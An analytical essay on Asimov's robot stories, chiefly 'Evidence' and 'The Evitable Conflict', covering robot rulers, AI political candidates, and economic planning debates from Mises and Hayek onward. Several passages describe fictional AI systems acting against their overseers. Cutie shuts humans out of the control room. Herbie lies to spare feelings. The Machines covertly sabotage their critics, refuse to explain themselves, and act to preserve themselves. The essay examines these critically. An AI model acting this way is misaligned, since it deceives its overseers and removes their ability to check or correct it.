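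Asimov suggests part of an answer in "Runaround", where the Laws affect a robot more strongly when the danger is greater. A $20 loss might have so little effect that a robot would barely notice it. But he doesn't explain whether 100,000 such losses would add up to a strong effect.

War poses the same problem as the madman case, but on a larger scale and with much less certainty. The robot knows that the madman is about to set the fire and who is in the house. A ruler who sends an army to stop an invasion can only guess how many people will die if it fights and how many if it surrenders. A robot that waited until it was sure might wait too long, and an enemy who knew about the First Law could take advantage of its reluctance to kill. Byerley never faces this choice. Calvin says the last World War came just before she was born, and by the time he heads the world government there is no foreign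 country left to fight.

Political philosophers call the general difficulty the problem of dirty hands. The question is whether anyone can govern well without sometimes doing wrong. Someone who thinks nobody can would expect Calvin's ideal executive either to govern badly or to break down mentally.

### Whose orders?

The Second Law makes a robot obey "the orders given it by human beings" without specifying which human beings. Calvin's comparison with a good person's deference to "proper authority" would narrow this down, but the Law doesn't include the word "proper".

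Quinn is human, so if Byerley is a robot, Quinn could have tried calling him on the visorphone and ordering him to withdraw. Once Byerley was mayor, anyone who got into his office could give him orders. Calvin is probably right that a robot has no greed for a briber to exploit, but a builder who wanted a city contract would not need a bribe. He could tell the mayor to sign, and the mayor would have to do it unless signing would harm someone.

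The First Law would often protect him. An overpriced contract costs the taxpayers money, so he could refuse to sign it on the grounds that signing would harm them. But nearly everything a mayor does leaves somebody slightly worse off. If such a small harm can cancel an order, he can find a reason to refuse almost any order, including one from the voters. If it can't, he has to obey the builder.

In Asimov's "Reason" (1941), a robot obeys the First Law while ignoring people altogether. Cutie works on a space station that beams energy to Earth. He decides that human beings are too feeble to have made him, and he shuts Powell and Donovan out of the control room. They are terrified, because a beam that wanders off target would burn up populated land. Cutie keeps it steady through a storm, better than they could have done. Powell then realises that Cutie has been following the First Law without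 knowing it, since he protects people by keeping less capable human operators away from the controls. Powell and Donovan stop arguing with him and let him run the station.

Any ruler who thought himself more competent than his subjects could reason as Cutie does. Cutie happens to be right about the beam, and Powell can check this by reading the instruments, but checking whether a mayor is right about schools is harder.

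Calvin's phrase "proper authority" suggests a compromise. A robot mayor could obey the voters, the council and the courts, and ignore orders from private people. But then he would have to judge who has proper authority. In Asimov's later robot story "—That Thou Art Mindful of Him" (1974), U.S. Robots tries to build robots with this kind of judgement. The robots learn to weigh a person's mind, character and knowledge before deciding whether to obey. Two of them conclude that, by these standards, they are the human beings who most deserve obedience.

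### Shyster tricks

Byerley twice describes his own tactics as shyster tricks. At their first meeting he gets Lanning to say Quinn's name, which Lanning had meant to keep out of it, and calls this a cheap shyster trick. After the election he says the same of the punch. If he is human, these are the ordinary methods of a clever lawyer in a dirty campaign, but if he is a robot, he has deceived everyone who watched the speech and lied directly to Calvin by telling her that he hit a man.

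In the story, Byerley is careful never to say outright that he is human. He laughs at the charge that he is a robot, tells Quinn that nobody has proved it, and lets Harroway's warrant imply that he is human.

Calvin has good reason to leave honesty off her list of a robot's virtues. In "Liar!" (1941), U.S. Robots accidentally makes a robot, Herbie, who can read minds. He counts hurt feelings as harm under the First Law, so he tells people what they want to hear. He falsely tells Calvin that a colleague she is in love with loves her too, and the mathematician Peter Bogert that Lanning has resigned and that Bogert will take over his job. When Calvin finds out, she traps Herbie with a question he will hurt people by answering or by not answering, and she repeats it until he goes insane.

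A politician as sensitive as Herbie couldn't do the job, since every decision disappoints somebody and even winning an election hurts the loser. Byerley would need to tell a serious injury from hurt pride, and the brain that Calvin describes might manage it. But the Three Laws don't forbid lying, and the First Law sometimes seems to require it, so a robot with that ability could also decide that deceiving the voters would hurt them less than letting Quinn choose their mayor.

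Calvin approves of this, since her ideal robot would keep its nature secret to spare people's feelings. Herbie lied to her for the same kind of reason. A robot's ability to do the job doesn't settle whether anyone has the right to rule people on those terms.

### Software candidates and an AI minister

People have since tried to put software into office openly. In the British general election of July 2024, the businessman Steve Endacott stood in Brighton as "AI Steve" and got 179 votes. According to NDTV's *UK Says No To AI. Virtual Candidate Finishes Last In Polls* (2024), his avatar could talk to 10,000 voters at once and suggest policies, but the election watchdog said that Endacott himself would be the MP if he won.

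That summer, Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming. He promised to act as the "meat avatar" of VIC, a chatbot he had built on OpenAI's technology, and to let it make the decisions. VIC could not legally run itself because it was not a registered voter. *The rise and fall of America's AI mayoral candidate* (Thier, 2024) reports that OpenAI cut off VIC for breaking its rules on campaigning, that Miller quickly built a replacement, and that he won 327 of 11,036 votes.

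Albania went further in September 2025, when Prime Minister Edi Rama announced an AI minister called Diella, which had started as an assistant on a government website. Reporter.gr's *Ράμα* reports that he promised it would award all public contracts and make them "100%" free of corruption. Opposition deputies challenged the decrees that made Rama responsible for Diella, but the Constitutional Court rejected their case in October 2026 without deciding its merits. According to 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026), the court reasoned that Diella is a tool for processing data about tenders, not a member of the cabinet, and that the official who holds the legal power remains responsible. Two judges dissented because they thought a minister had to be a person.

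The decrees remain in force, but ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reports an investigation into alleged bid-rigging at the agency that developed Diella. Even if a machine can't be greedy, the people around it can be, and Calvin's advisers present the same problem.

All three were announced as AI, while Byerley, if he is a robot, hides it. Zëri's *Rama* (2026) quotes the prime minister telling the United Nations that behind every public decision there must be a human institution and a name that people can call to account. Byerley's voters also had a name, but if Quinn was right, it belonged to the man in the wheelchair, and they had elected a robot that was using it.

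## How do the Machines run the world economy?

In "The Evitable Conflict", four Machines work out what the world's farms, mines and factories should produce. They are unelected, unlike Byerley, who may himself be a robot. Each Machine handles one Region alongside a human Vice-Co-ordinator. Byerley's own office is in New York.

| Region | Capital | Area (million square miles) | Population (millions) | Vice-Co-ordinator |
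|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern | Shanghai | 7.5 | 1,700 | Ching Hso-lin |
| Tropic | Capital City, in Nigeria | 22 | 500 | Lincoln Ngoma |
| European | Geneva | 4 | 300 | Madame Szegeczowska |
| Northern | Ottawa | 18 | 800 | Hiram Mackenzie |

The Eastern Region runs from India to China and Indonesia, and feeds half of humanity largely on yeast grown in vats and flavoured as beefsteak or iced fruit. The Tropic Region covers most of Africa and Latin America, and is the only one where immigration adds more people than births do. The European Region includes Argentina but not Britain, and its population is falling. The Northern Region, still the richest, combines the United States and the former Soviet Union, though the story came out in the month the Korean War began.

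### Ten generations of brains

Vincent Silver, the research director of U.S. Robots, tells Byerley that a team of mathematicians spends several years designing a positronic brain that can do calculations like their own. They use it to design a more complicated brain, then use that one to design the next, and the Machines are the result of ten such steps. When Byerley asks him to have his staff check the Machines for faults, Silver says that no human being could. He is still sure that there are none, because the Machines correct themselves and an error in their circuits would violate the laws of nature. Calvin remarks that roboticists should perhaps die out, since they no longer understand what they make.

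Silver could defend his certainty by saying that each brain's reliability assured the next one's, so the mathematicians' confidence in the first step carried through to the tenth. But small doubts would accumulate. If each step had a 99% chance of producing a sound brain, and any flaw survived to the end, the last brain would have about a 90% chance (0.99^10) of being sound. His claim also covers only the circuits, and a Machine that makes no arithmetic errors can still draw up a bad plan from incomplete figures.

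People can still judge the Machines by results. Ching puts the past year's waste, including both gluts and shortages, at under a tenth of one per cent of his Region's turnover. This figure shows whether goods matched demand, but not whether another plan would have made people better off, since only a Machine could draw one up.

Engineers also cannot check one Machine against another. Each Machine uses the other three's results as data and assumes they are right, so a fault in one would appear in all four, as Calvin points out. An engineer looking at four bad plans could not tell which Machine had gone wrong first.

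Byerley says the Machines only collect and analyse enormous amounts of data very quickly, and aren't the super-brains of the Sunday newspapers. Calvin adds that they have no personality, and that their work is so specialised that the Three Laws have little room to conflict, as they did in the robot Speedy on Mercury. This makes a Machine sound more like a calculator than a mayor, although its calculations cover everybody's work and food.

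The Machines also have no police. Byerley says people follow the Machines' advice because they know it is the wisest course, and he later admits that a Machine cannot enforce an answer. Company directors can still ignore the advice or never ask for it. Szegeczowska suspects that the Northern firm running the Almaden mines hasn't been consulting the Machine, but its directors told her that they had, and she has no evidence against them.

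### Iowa in July

Byerley wonders whether someone could mislead a Machine with false figures. Mackenzie says it is almost impossible, because people and mechanical devices screen all the data first, and the Machine then compares each new figure with everything else it knows. If someone told it to plan farming around an average July temperature of 57 degrees Fahrenheit in Iowa, it would refuse to answer. Iowa's real July average is in the low seventies, and the Machine has years of data that make 57 practically impossible.

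Mackenzie says that people and Machines can test a fact only by checking whether it fits the other data. They could therefore reject a strange fact that is true. In June 1816, for example, snow fell in New England after the eruption of Mount Tambora in Indonesia. A Machine with no record of such a summer might reject the reports just when farmers most needed a new plan.

Some invented figures show when the Machine should accept an unlikely report. Suppose that a weather office mistakenly reports 57 once in 1,000 reports, and that Iowa really has such a cold July once in a million years. After one report, a mistake is 1,000 times more likely than a cold July, so the Machine is right to reject the report. Two offices would both make the same mistake once in a million times, which is as rare as the cold July. After three matching reports, a cold July is 1,000 times more likely than three mistakes,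 so the Machine should accept them.

This works only if the three offices make their mistakes independently. One person who controlled all of them could send in the same lie three times. Mackenzie grants that a Machine would accept a false figure that came as part of a consistent set, but he is too confident that no human could fake a subtle enough set. In Soviet Uzbekistan in the 1970s and early 1980s, officials reported huge amounts of cotton that nobody had picked, and bribed people further along the chain to accept it on paper. A Machine would probably have caught them sooner than Moscow did, by comparing the reported harvest with the cloth the mills produced, but the officials had gone some way towards faking the whole set.

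### The cotton buyers

Mackenzie's example of what a Machine can't do also comes from cotton. An experienced buyer pulls a tuft from a bale, looks at it, feels it, teases it out, listens to it crackle and perhaps touches it with his tongue. He then assigns the cotton to one of about a dozen classes, which determine its price and how mills blend it. He weighs dozens of qualities at once, and no textile chemist knows exactly what they are. The buyer can't explain his choice either, and can only ask, "Can't you tell it's class-such-and-such?" So nobody can give the Machine the data it would need to replace him.

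Ngoma gives a sillier example. A building project in Mexico once ran short of workers because not enough women lived nearby, and nobody had thought to give the Machine "sexual data". The planners could easily have counted the women, but they hadn't realised that it mattered.

Mackenzie concludes from such cases that the Machine is only a tool. It does the calculations, while people go on discovering new data and thinking of the right questions. He has a point about the cotton and the women, but the buyers limit the Machine less than he suggests. A buyer who can't explain his judgement can still report it as a class number, which the Machine can use in its planning as it would a thermometer reading.

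### What the Vice-Co-ordinators still decide

Ching calls his job largely a sinecure and says the Machine does everything. He knows a great deal about yeast and explains to Byerley why each of two thousand strains needs its own diet, but the Machine predicts which strain people will want next. When a factory owner in his Region went out of business, the Machine found another use for the building, which Ching remembers only as something useful.

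Ngoma boasts that the Machine is a convenience and that the Tropics could manage without it, but he describes his routine as "We feed it data. We take its results. We do what it says." His administration still handles personnel, and after a cave-in on the Mexican Canal it offered the engineer in charge a lower position, which led him to quit. Even then, Ngoma relied on the Machine's finding that the engineer had miscalculated.

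Szegeczowska says that little is expected of her. Her Machine tells Europe that it is best off as an economic appendage of the North. She doesn't mind, because Europe has peace after seven thousand years of war, and she compares it to Greece under the Romans, which gave up power but kept its philosophy and art. She is the shrewdest of the four regional co-ordinators, and works out that Byerley suspects the Machines.

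Mackenzie has the highest opinion of the human role in running the economy, yet he doesn't mention a single decision he has made himself. His division of labour, in which people ask questions and the Machine answers them, also doesn't hold in Europe. He would leave people to decide a question like whether Europeans should live as a comfortable dependency, but Szegeczowska reports the Machine's answer as settled.

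The Vice-Co-ordinators hire and demote, move workers and collect data, but none of them decides what to produce. Byerley, who tells Ngoma it is just his function to be curious, has more freedom. He can tour the Regions, question officials, ask a Machine for an explanation and propose laws to a Congress.

### Byerley's theory of history

Byerley trusts the Machines partly because of his view of history, which he explains to Calvin at the start of the story. He says that conflicts that seemed inevitable disappeared when conditions changed. The great powers of Europe fought for centuries over whether the Habsburgs or the French royal house should dominate the continent, until the French Revolution brought down one family and eventually the other. Catholics and Protestants fought until industry in England and nationalism elsewhere gave people other concerns, and Europe is still half Catholic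 and half Protestant. Then the colonial powers fought over the rest of the world, until nationalism there ended the contest.

People in the twentieth century quarrelled over economic systems, and this time atomic weapons meant that they might not live to see the quarrel fade. Byerley says robots and space travel arrived just in time. Neither Adam Smith nor Karl Marx made much sense in the new conditions, and both systems adapted until they were almost the same. Calvin tells him that his observations aren't very profound. She calls the robots a deus ex machina in a double sense, because the Latin phrase, "god from the machine", refers to a god lowered onto the stage to rescue a plot, and the robots were literally machines.

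Force has settled more conflicts than Byerley admits. His phrase about a Europe that could not exist "half one and half the other" echoes Abraham Lincoln, who said in 1858 that the United States could not endure half slave and half free. Many Americans also thought the conflict over slavery was inevitable, and a war did end slavery. The Habsburgs lost their throne in 1918, at the end of a world war.

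Byerley's theory also gives him little reason to expect permanent peace. He says that the end of each problem created another, and that the world has the Machines because a robot economy may have problems of its own. Yet he then claims that the Machines will prevent all future wars. Nobody will be short of food or work, but by his own account the earlier wars were fought over dynasties and religion, not shortages.

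### Does it matter who owns the factories?

Byerley thinks the Machines have made the old argument between capitalism and socialism pointless. Whether a person, a nation or all mankind owns a factory, the owner can only sensibly use it as the Machine directs.

That covers only control, which is one part of ownership. An owner can also sell the property and keep the profits, and Asimov doesn't explain how his world shares profits. Szegeczowska thinks ownership matters. The Northern firm is selling the Almaden mines to a group of Spaniards, and she is pleased because she finds it humiliating for a Northern company to advertise Europe's dependence. She also expects the Spaniards to follow the Machine more faithfully. If some owners follow its advice and others don't, it matters who owns the mine.

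### Could anyone calculate a whole economy?

Economists had been arguing about this for thirty years when Asimov wrote the story. The Harvard economist Wassily Leontief had worked out part of the arithmetic. His input-output tables, which he began to publish in 1936, list how much each industry buys from every other. Suppose, with invented figures, that a ton of steel takes half a ton of coal to make, and that digging a ton of coal uses up a tenth of a ton of steel. Customers want 95 tons of steel. If S and C are the total tons of steel and coal to produce, then

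S = 95 + 0.1 × C

C = 0.5 × S

The answer is 100 tons of steel and 50 tons of coal, and the mines use 5 tons of the steel. A planner who ordered only the 95 tons that customers wanted would leave them almost 5 tons short. A real economy needs an equation for every industry, and in 1949 Leontief used one of Harvard's early computers to solve a version with 42 of them. His method takes the recipes and the customers' wishes as given, but Ching's Machine also has to predict which kinds of yeast will be in fashion.

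The socialist calculation debate was about where such information would come from. In 1920 the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that without private owners to buy and sell factories, steel and land, these things would have no real prices, and planners couldn't use them efficiently. A planner choosing between a railway tunnel and a longer route round the hill can count the steel, land and fuel each would use, but without prices he can't tell which choice wastes less. In the 1930s the socialist economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner answered that a planning board could set the prices itself. Lange thought it could correct them by trial and error, raising the price of whatever ran short and lowering the price of whatever piled up. Under his plan, World Steel's surplus would be a routine reason to cut the price of steel, but it alarms Byerley because a Machine should have foreseen it.

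The economist Friedrich Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, objected that no single mind could have all the facts such a board would need. Much useful knowledge concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as a half-empty ship about to sail or an idle machine. It is spread among many people and goes out of date quickly. Statistics leave it out, because a statistician must group together things that differ in quality or location. Prices solve the problem without anyone having to collect the facts. If a tin mine closes, tin becomes more expensive, and thousands of people use less of it without knowing why.

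### Hayek and the cotton buyers

Hayek and Mackenzie both describe skilled people on the spot who know something that a central planner doesn't. Hayek's shipper could tell a planner about his empty hold in one sentence, though it might arrive too late to be of use, while Mackenzie's cotton buyer can't explain what he knows, however much time he has. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi later called the buyer's kind of knowledge tacit.

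Hayek's shipper is the harder case for a planner, because the planner needs his information in time to use it. The Machines might manage this, since Asimov gives them almost unlimited data and speed, though he doesn't explain who would report every empty hold. The cotton buyer's skill is no longer beyond machines, as the U.S. Department of Agriculture now grades American cotton mainly with instruments that measure qualities such as fibre length, strength and colour.

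In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025), Brynjolfsson and Hitzig treat Hayek's local knowledge as partly tacit and argue that AI can increasingly extract it. Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, as in a chain of cafés. If a manager can't pass on her knowledge, the business does better when she owns her ovens, because she then has more reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes. If AI can copy her knowledge, headquarters may do better by owning and co-ordinating everything.

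They give a condition for this. Let λ (lambda) be the number of times more valuable a manager's extra effort becomes when headquarters directs both cafés together, and let α (alpha) be the share of that effort's value that she could produce without headquarters. Joint direction multiplies one part of her reward, worth a sixth in the model, by λ. Owning her own café leaves that part at a sixth but adds half of α. Central ownership gives her the stronger incentive when

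λ ÷ 6 > 1 ÷ 6 + α ÷ 2, which is the same as λ > 1 + 3α.

Headquarters always works harder under central ownership in this model, so the condition is enough to make the whole business better off. If a manager could produce a tenth of the value alone, central ownership is better once co-ordination makes her effort worth more than 1.3 times as much. The Machines co-ordinate the whole planet, so their λ is presumably large. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that centralisation could also concentrate political power and give people less reason to learn. Byerley, by contrast, can hold that ownership hardly matters because his Machines obey the First Law, not their owners.

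An essay on the story from AIER, an American free-market institute, argues that no machine could plan the economy. Someone who pays $2 for a bottle of water on a hot day reveals that it is worth at least that much to her, and that information didn't exist before she bought it. Machines that directed all exchange would therefore lose the data they need. This would be a decisive objection to a planner who issued everyone with rations, but Asimov's people still choose among flavours of yeast, buy companies and drive each other out of business, so his Machines have plenty of choices to learn from. If every firm follows the same advice, though, nobody tries the odd ideas that the Machine would have rejected, so nobody finds out whether they would have worked.

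Economists still disagree. Acemoglu (2023), in *Would AI-Enabled Communism Work?*, suggested that AI may have changed the debate even if Hayek was right. Zou, in *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem*, accepts that AI strengthens the case for some kinds of planning but thinks Hayek's main argument still holds.

### The governing machine

The idea of computers directing a world economy predates Asimov's Machines. Norbert Wiener, an American mathematician, published *Cybernetics*, on control and communication in animals and machines, in October 1948. On 28 December the French newspaper *Le Monde* printed a review by Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar trained in logic. Dubarle went further than the book and imagined a *machine à gouverner*, or governing machine, that would gather information on production and markets, allow for average human psychology, and work out what was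 likely to happen next. It might serve many states or a single world government. *La machine à gouverner* (Triclot, 2010) points out that hardly any computers worthy of the name existed when Dubarle wrote this.

Dubarle thought such a machine would make the state the best-informed player in every game. The state could then leave everyone else to choose between almost immediate ruin and co-operation with the plan, "sans violence étrangère" (without outside violence). This suggests how the Machines could manage without police. A factory owner who ignored his Machine would break no law, but he would have to compete with firms that had better advice.

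Dubarle also saw that prediction might fail because people change their behaviour in response to the game. The Gallup poll had just got the American presidential election wrong. He thought the system could be stable only if most people were either unaware enough for skilled players to exploit them or willing to leave the decisions to a few privileged players. Byerley believes that his world depends on that willingness. Dubarle feared a world state that kept the masses statistically happy through deliberate injustice and was "worse than hell" for anyone who saw clearly. Triclot reports that by September 1950 Dubarle was much calmer, and wrote that the means for scientific government hardly existed and there was time to think about it.

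Wiener answered him in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, later revised). He translated long passages of the review, but said that the machine was far too crude to take control of humanity by itself, and that the danger was that a person or a group would use it to control everyone else. Asimov rules out this danger by giving the Machines the First Law, which is a constraint in the sense used in Wiener's book. The book distinguishes a learning machine's preferences, which experience can change, from its constraints, which nothing can change. A chess machine without the rules built in as constraints might learn to do something other than play chess.

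Wiener set a stricter condition, though, writing that people should not let a machine decide their conduct unless they had first examined the laws of its action and found its principles acceptable. Silver can state the law that his Machines obey, but he can't examine how they apply it.

There is no good evidence that Asimov took the Machines from any of these writers. The opening of *I, Robot* mentions Calvin's graduate work in cybernetics, so Asimov knew Wiener's word by then, but that doesn't show that he had read Wiener, let alone a review in a French newspaper. The AIER essay suggests that he didn't know Hayek's argument either. The only hint in the story that he did is the cotton buyer who judges a tuft of cotton partly by touching it to his tongue.

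## What are the Machines doing to their opponents, and does Calvin's explanation hold up?

The problems Byerley brings to Calvin are small. World Steel has overproduced by 20,000 long tons, which he says is no more than a few days of world demand. If anything, he overstates the surplus, since the world's steelworks made about that much every hour in 1950. The Mexican Canal will open two months late, which matters little. He could send mining experts to Almaden if the mercury shortage got worse, and find work in Java or Ceylon for engineers from Tientsin, where some of the food vats have closed. But he has a longer list of similar problems, and the Machines shouldn't make errors of any size.

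The regional officials have an ordinary explanation for nearly every problem. Ching also mentions an iodine plant that failed, which wasn't on Byerley's list. When Byerley looks into the people involved, he finds that many belong to the Society for Humanity, which campaigns against the Machines.

| Trouble | What officials tell Byerley | Society members involved | What becomes of them |
|---|---|---|---|
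| Steel surplus | Nothing specific | Five directors of World Steel | They are losing their grip on the industry "or will", according to Calvin |
| Late canal | A cave-in followed a mistake in the calculations | Francisco Villafranca, the engineer in charge | He resigns when his employers offer him a lower post |
| Mercury shortage | The owners may be ignoring the Machine | At least one man at Consolidated Cinnabar, which runs the mines | The company is selling the mines |
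| Closed food vats | Tastes in yeast keep changing | None | A few thousand workers, not known to be members, lose their jobs for a time |
| Failed iodine plant | A more efficient plant opened in the same city | Rama Vrasayana, who ran the failed plant | He works for his rival as an engineer, with less pay and responsibility |

### Byerley blames the Society

Byerley concludes by elimination that someone must be ignoring the Machines' answers. Silver has assured him that the Machines have no faults, and Mackenzie has told him that nobody can feed them false figures. The Machines can't make anyone obey them, and Szegeczowska has already hinted that Northern companies don't follow their instructions.

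He then looks for a motive. While the Machines run the economy, no group can seize more power at everyone else's expense, so a group that wants to do so would gain if people lost faith in the Machines and abandoned them. The East and the Tropics have old grievances against the North, but they are too busy growing to want a war. Europeans remember ruling the world, but Europe has no military strength. The North is still the strongest Region, and some Northerners fear that the Tropics will overtake it. The Society is mainly a Northern organisation, and its members include heads of factories and farming combines who hate being what they call "the Machine's office-boy."

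Calvin points out that these men have all done badly. Byerley says this is to be expected, because anyone who ignores the best advice gets worse results. He thinks they are accepting losses now in the hope of gaining from the confusion later. If so, they are very poor conspirators. Villafranca and Vrasayana have lost the posts from which they could have done more damage, and the directors of World Steel have achieved only an hour's worth of surplus steel.

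Byerley plans to outlaw the Society, remove its members from every responsible post, and require anyone who wants an executive or technical job to sign an oath that they don't belong to it. He admits that this is "a certain surrender of basic civil liberties", but he is sure that Congress will agree. When he ran for mayor twenty years earlier, he refused an X-ray in the name of his rights and promised to defend other people's. His plan would end people's careers for joining a lawful society, without showing that any particular member had disobeyed a Machine.

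American readers in June 1950 knew about such measures. In March 1947 President Truman set up a programme to check the loyalty of federal employees. His order, reproduced in Truman Library's *Executive Order 9835*, called for "complete and unswerving loyalty" from them. According to Truman Library's *Truman's Loyalty Program*, the Attorney General's office drew up lists of "subversive" organisations, and taking part in protests or strikes could be enough to start an investigation. Other measures of the time were closer to Byerley's oath. The Taft–Hartley Act of 1947 required union officers to swear that they were not Communists before their unions could use the federal labour board, and in 1949 the University of California told its staff to sign a similar statement.

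Byerley's plan is harsher than Truman's order because it covers every executive and technical job on Earth and makes membership enough to disqualify someone. In Teaching American History's *Statement by the President on the Government's Employee Loyalty Program*, Truman insists that membership of a listed organisation is only one piece of evidence about an employee. The parallel isn't exact, because the members Byerley worries about are company directors, not Communists.

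Calvin tells him that the plan won't work. If he tries it, she says, he will find himself in trouble at every turn.

### Calvin's argument

Calvin accepts that the Machines make no mistakes and that nobody can feed them false data. She then argues as follows.

1. When an executive departs from a Machine's instructions, what he did becomes part of the data for its next problem.
2. The Machine can therefore work out how far he tends to depart from them, and in which direction.
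3. It biases its next instructions so that his disobedience produces the result it wanted all along.
4. Disobedience therefore can't be the cause of the errors, so the Machines must intend them.
5. The Machines work for all humanity, so the First Law forbids them to harm humanity or to let it come to harm.
6. Economic trouble harms humanity most, and the likeliest cause of it in future is the destruction of the Machines.
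7. The Machines must therefore protect themselves, and they do so by arranging small failures that cost their opponents their positions.

Some invented figures show how the correction would work. Suppose that the world needs 1,000,000 tons of steel from a firm whose directors like to show their independence by making 2% more than the Machine tells them to. When it told them 900,000 tons they made 918,000, and when it told them 950,000 they made 969,000. The Machine now needs an order that comes to 1,000,000 after the directors have added their 2%:

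order × 1.02 = 1,000,000, so order = 1,000,000 ÷ 1.02 ≈ 980,392 tons

The directors add their 2%, the firm makes 1,000,000 tons, and they believe that they have defied the Machine.

If the Machine wants to be rid of these directors, it can tell them to make 1,000,000 tons. They make 1,020,000, which is 20,000 too many, and take the blame. The Machine doesn't have to lie to them, because the world needs 1,000,000 tons. It only has to stop lowering its orders to allow for their overproduction. An auditor who compared the order with demand would find that the Machine had been right and the firm had disobeyed. But in the months when everything went well, he would find orders almost 20,000 tons too low and might think the Machine was faulty.

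In this example, Byerley is right that the directors disobeyed, and Calvin is right that the Machine chose to let their disobedience show. Her claim that nobody can disobey a Machine therefore means only that disobedience has no effect until the Machine allows it to.

Even this is too strong, because the Machine can only correct for habits. If someone has never disobeyed before, it has no record of disobedience to work from, although it might guess from the behaviour of similar people. Nor can it predict a director who tosses a coin each month to decide whether to make 2% too much or 2% too little. Whatever it tells him, his output will miss the target by about 2%, and it can only make up the difference afterwards by changing its orders to other mills. If the directors worked out what the Machine was doing, they could sabotage it by obeying. If it told them to make 980,392 tons, they would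 make exactly that and leave the world 19,608 tons short.

A firm that never consulted its Machine would get no instructions for the Machine to adjust, and Szegeczowska suspects that Consolidated Cinnabar is such a firm. The Machine could still compensate by telling other mines to produce more, but there would be an unintended shortage until they did. So some errors could remain even if the Machines corrected for disobedience as well as possible.

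### From protecting people to protecting humanity

Calvin restates the First Law to forbid a Machine to harm humanity, or to let humanity "come to harm" by doing nothing. Asimov later named this the Zeroth Law, and SF Encyclopedia's *Laws of Robotics* notes that he stated it outright in *Robots and Empire* (1985).

Calvin's only reason for the change is that the Machines work for all humanity and not for any single person. But that doesn't settle whom they may harm. A water company serves a whole city, and that doesn't entitle it to make one customer ill for the benefit of the rest. Calvin also doesn't explain how the change came about in the Machines' brains. Silver's mathematicians may have designed it, or it may have developed unnoticed over the ten generations of design. Byerley doesn't object, probably because he already believes something similar. Earlier in the evening he told her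 that the Machines "have the good of humanity at heart" because of the First Law.

The original Law still has some effect. Calvin says that a Machine can't harm a human being "more than minimally, and that only to save a greater number". The humanity version sets no such limit, so the limit must come from the Law that protects individuals. Her example is Vrasayana, who has lost his factory but can still earn a living.

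"Minimally" could mean that the harm must be small, or that it must be no greater than necessary. If a member of the Society were about to blow up all four Machines and could be stopped only by killing him, the Machines would have to let him do it on the first reading and kill him on the second. Calvin said in "Evidence" that a robot would kill a madman to save a household, so she presumably means the second. In that case, the Machines would have left Vrasayana with a comfortable new job only because nothing worse was needed to stop him.

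The madman was also about to set fire to the house, while the Society is a small group that might one day persuade people to give up the Machines. Calvin moves from the first case to the second without mentioning this difference. A rule that allows harm to prevent a distant and uncertain danger would allow much more than a rule for emergencies, because almost any critic might eventually contribute to such a danger.

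### The engineer and the factory manager

Byerley hears only one opponent's side of the story, Villafranca's, and he hears it from Ngoma. After a cave-in on the canal, officials ran Villafranca's original data through the Machine again. The new answer accounted for the effect of heavy rain on the sides of the cut, unlike the one Villafranca had used. Villafranca protested that the Machine had given him a different answer the first time and that he had followed it faithfully. Ngoma doesn't believe him and says Villafranca was hardly going to blame himself.

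If Calvin is right, Villafranca was telling the truth, and he lost his post because the Machine gave him a wrong answer and then gave his employers the right one. This is much worse than letting some directors suffer for their own habits. Nobody could then rely on a particular answer, even from a Machine with faultless circuits, because the person asking can't know whether it considers him a threat.

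The method was also dangerous. Ngoma says that nobody died, "as I remember", but he can't find the documents, and a cave-in on a construction site could easily kill someone. A Machine that knew the weather and the work schedule might have chosen a time when the cut was empty. Otherwise it risked the lives of labourers who had nothing to do with the Society in order to demote one engineer.

The two answers could have a more ordinary explanation. Mackenzie says that the Machine's experience increases by the second, so by the time officials repeated the calculation it probably had reports of the rain, and perhaps of the cave-in. Both answers could have been honest, with the second based on more information. Villafranca could also have misread the first answer, or lied. A written copy of that answer would show whether he followed it, but nobody in the story mentions one.

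Vrasayana's case is harder for Byerley to explain. Byerley thinks that members of the Society ignore good advice, but if Ching is right, the Machine never warned Vrasayana to modernise his plant or merge it with another, so he had no advice to ignore. Calvin can easily explain the missing warning, since withholding it would be the gentlest way for a Machine to ruin him.

### "The matter admits of no explanation"

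Before touring the Regions, Byerley secretly had the Machine's staff give it the data behind the steel decision, its own answer and a report of the surplus, and ask it to explain the difference. It replied, "The matter admits of no explanation."

Silver could think of two reasons for this. The Machine might not have had enough data, which he thought unlikely, or the First Law might prevent it from admitting that it could give an answer that would harm a human being. Calvin accepts the second reason but disagrees about whom the answer would harm. She says the Machine refused to admit any explanation, which is different from claiming that none existed or that it couldn't find one. In her view, it refused because people would be unhappy to learn that the Machines were deciding their future, and the knowledge might hurt their pride.

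Calvin treats "admits" as if it meant "confesses". In ordinary English, "admits of" means "leaves room for", so a question that admits of no doubt is one about which there is no doubt. On this reading, the Machine said that there is no explanation, which is exactly what Calvin says it didn't say. It also said that the matter, not the Machine, admits of none. Calvin could still be right about its motives, since the Three Laws don't forbid lying, but its choice of words would then be no evidence for her theory.

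The answer is also strange if the Machine wanted to avoid suspicion. It could have falsely blamed a clerk for miscounting the stock, and Byerley might have been satisfied. That might have got the clerk into trouble, but on Calvin's account the Machines had been willing to do that to Villafranca. Perhaps the difference is that Villafranca, unlike the clerk, was an opponent.

Calvin doesn't treat the secret as very dangerous. She tells it to Byerley the same evening, and five years later she repeats it to a reporter whose agency has a potential audience of three billion. If this knowledge would harm humanity, she ought to have kept quiet and the Machines ought to have stopped the interview from appearing, but as far as a reader can tell, the reporter publishes it.

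### How good is the evidence?

When Byerley complains that she can't be sure, Calvin says her explanation is "a guess based on a lifetime's experience with robots." Earlier that evening, she called her only method of studying robots "virtually useless" on the Machines because the Laws have so little room for interplay in them. Yet her account of the Machine's silence depends on that interplay, since the Second Law required it to answer Byerley's staff and the First Law prevented it. If she can work this out after all, the Machines have more in common with ordinary robots than she admitted.

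Almost anything that happens would fit Calvin's explanation. Whether a Machine's plan succeeds or fails, she can say the Machine intended the result. If a member of the Society keeps his job, she can say he must be harmless, and if an outsider loses his, she can say he must have been a threat that nobody else had noticed. Asking the Machines wouldn't settle the question, because they would deny it or refuse to answer.

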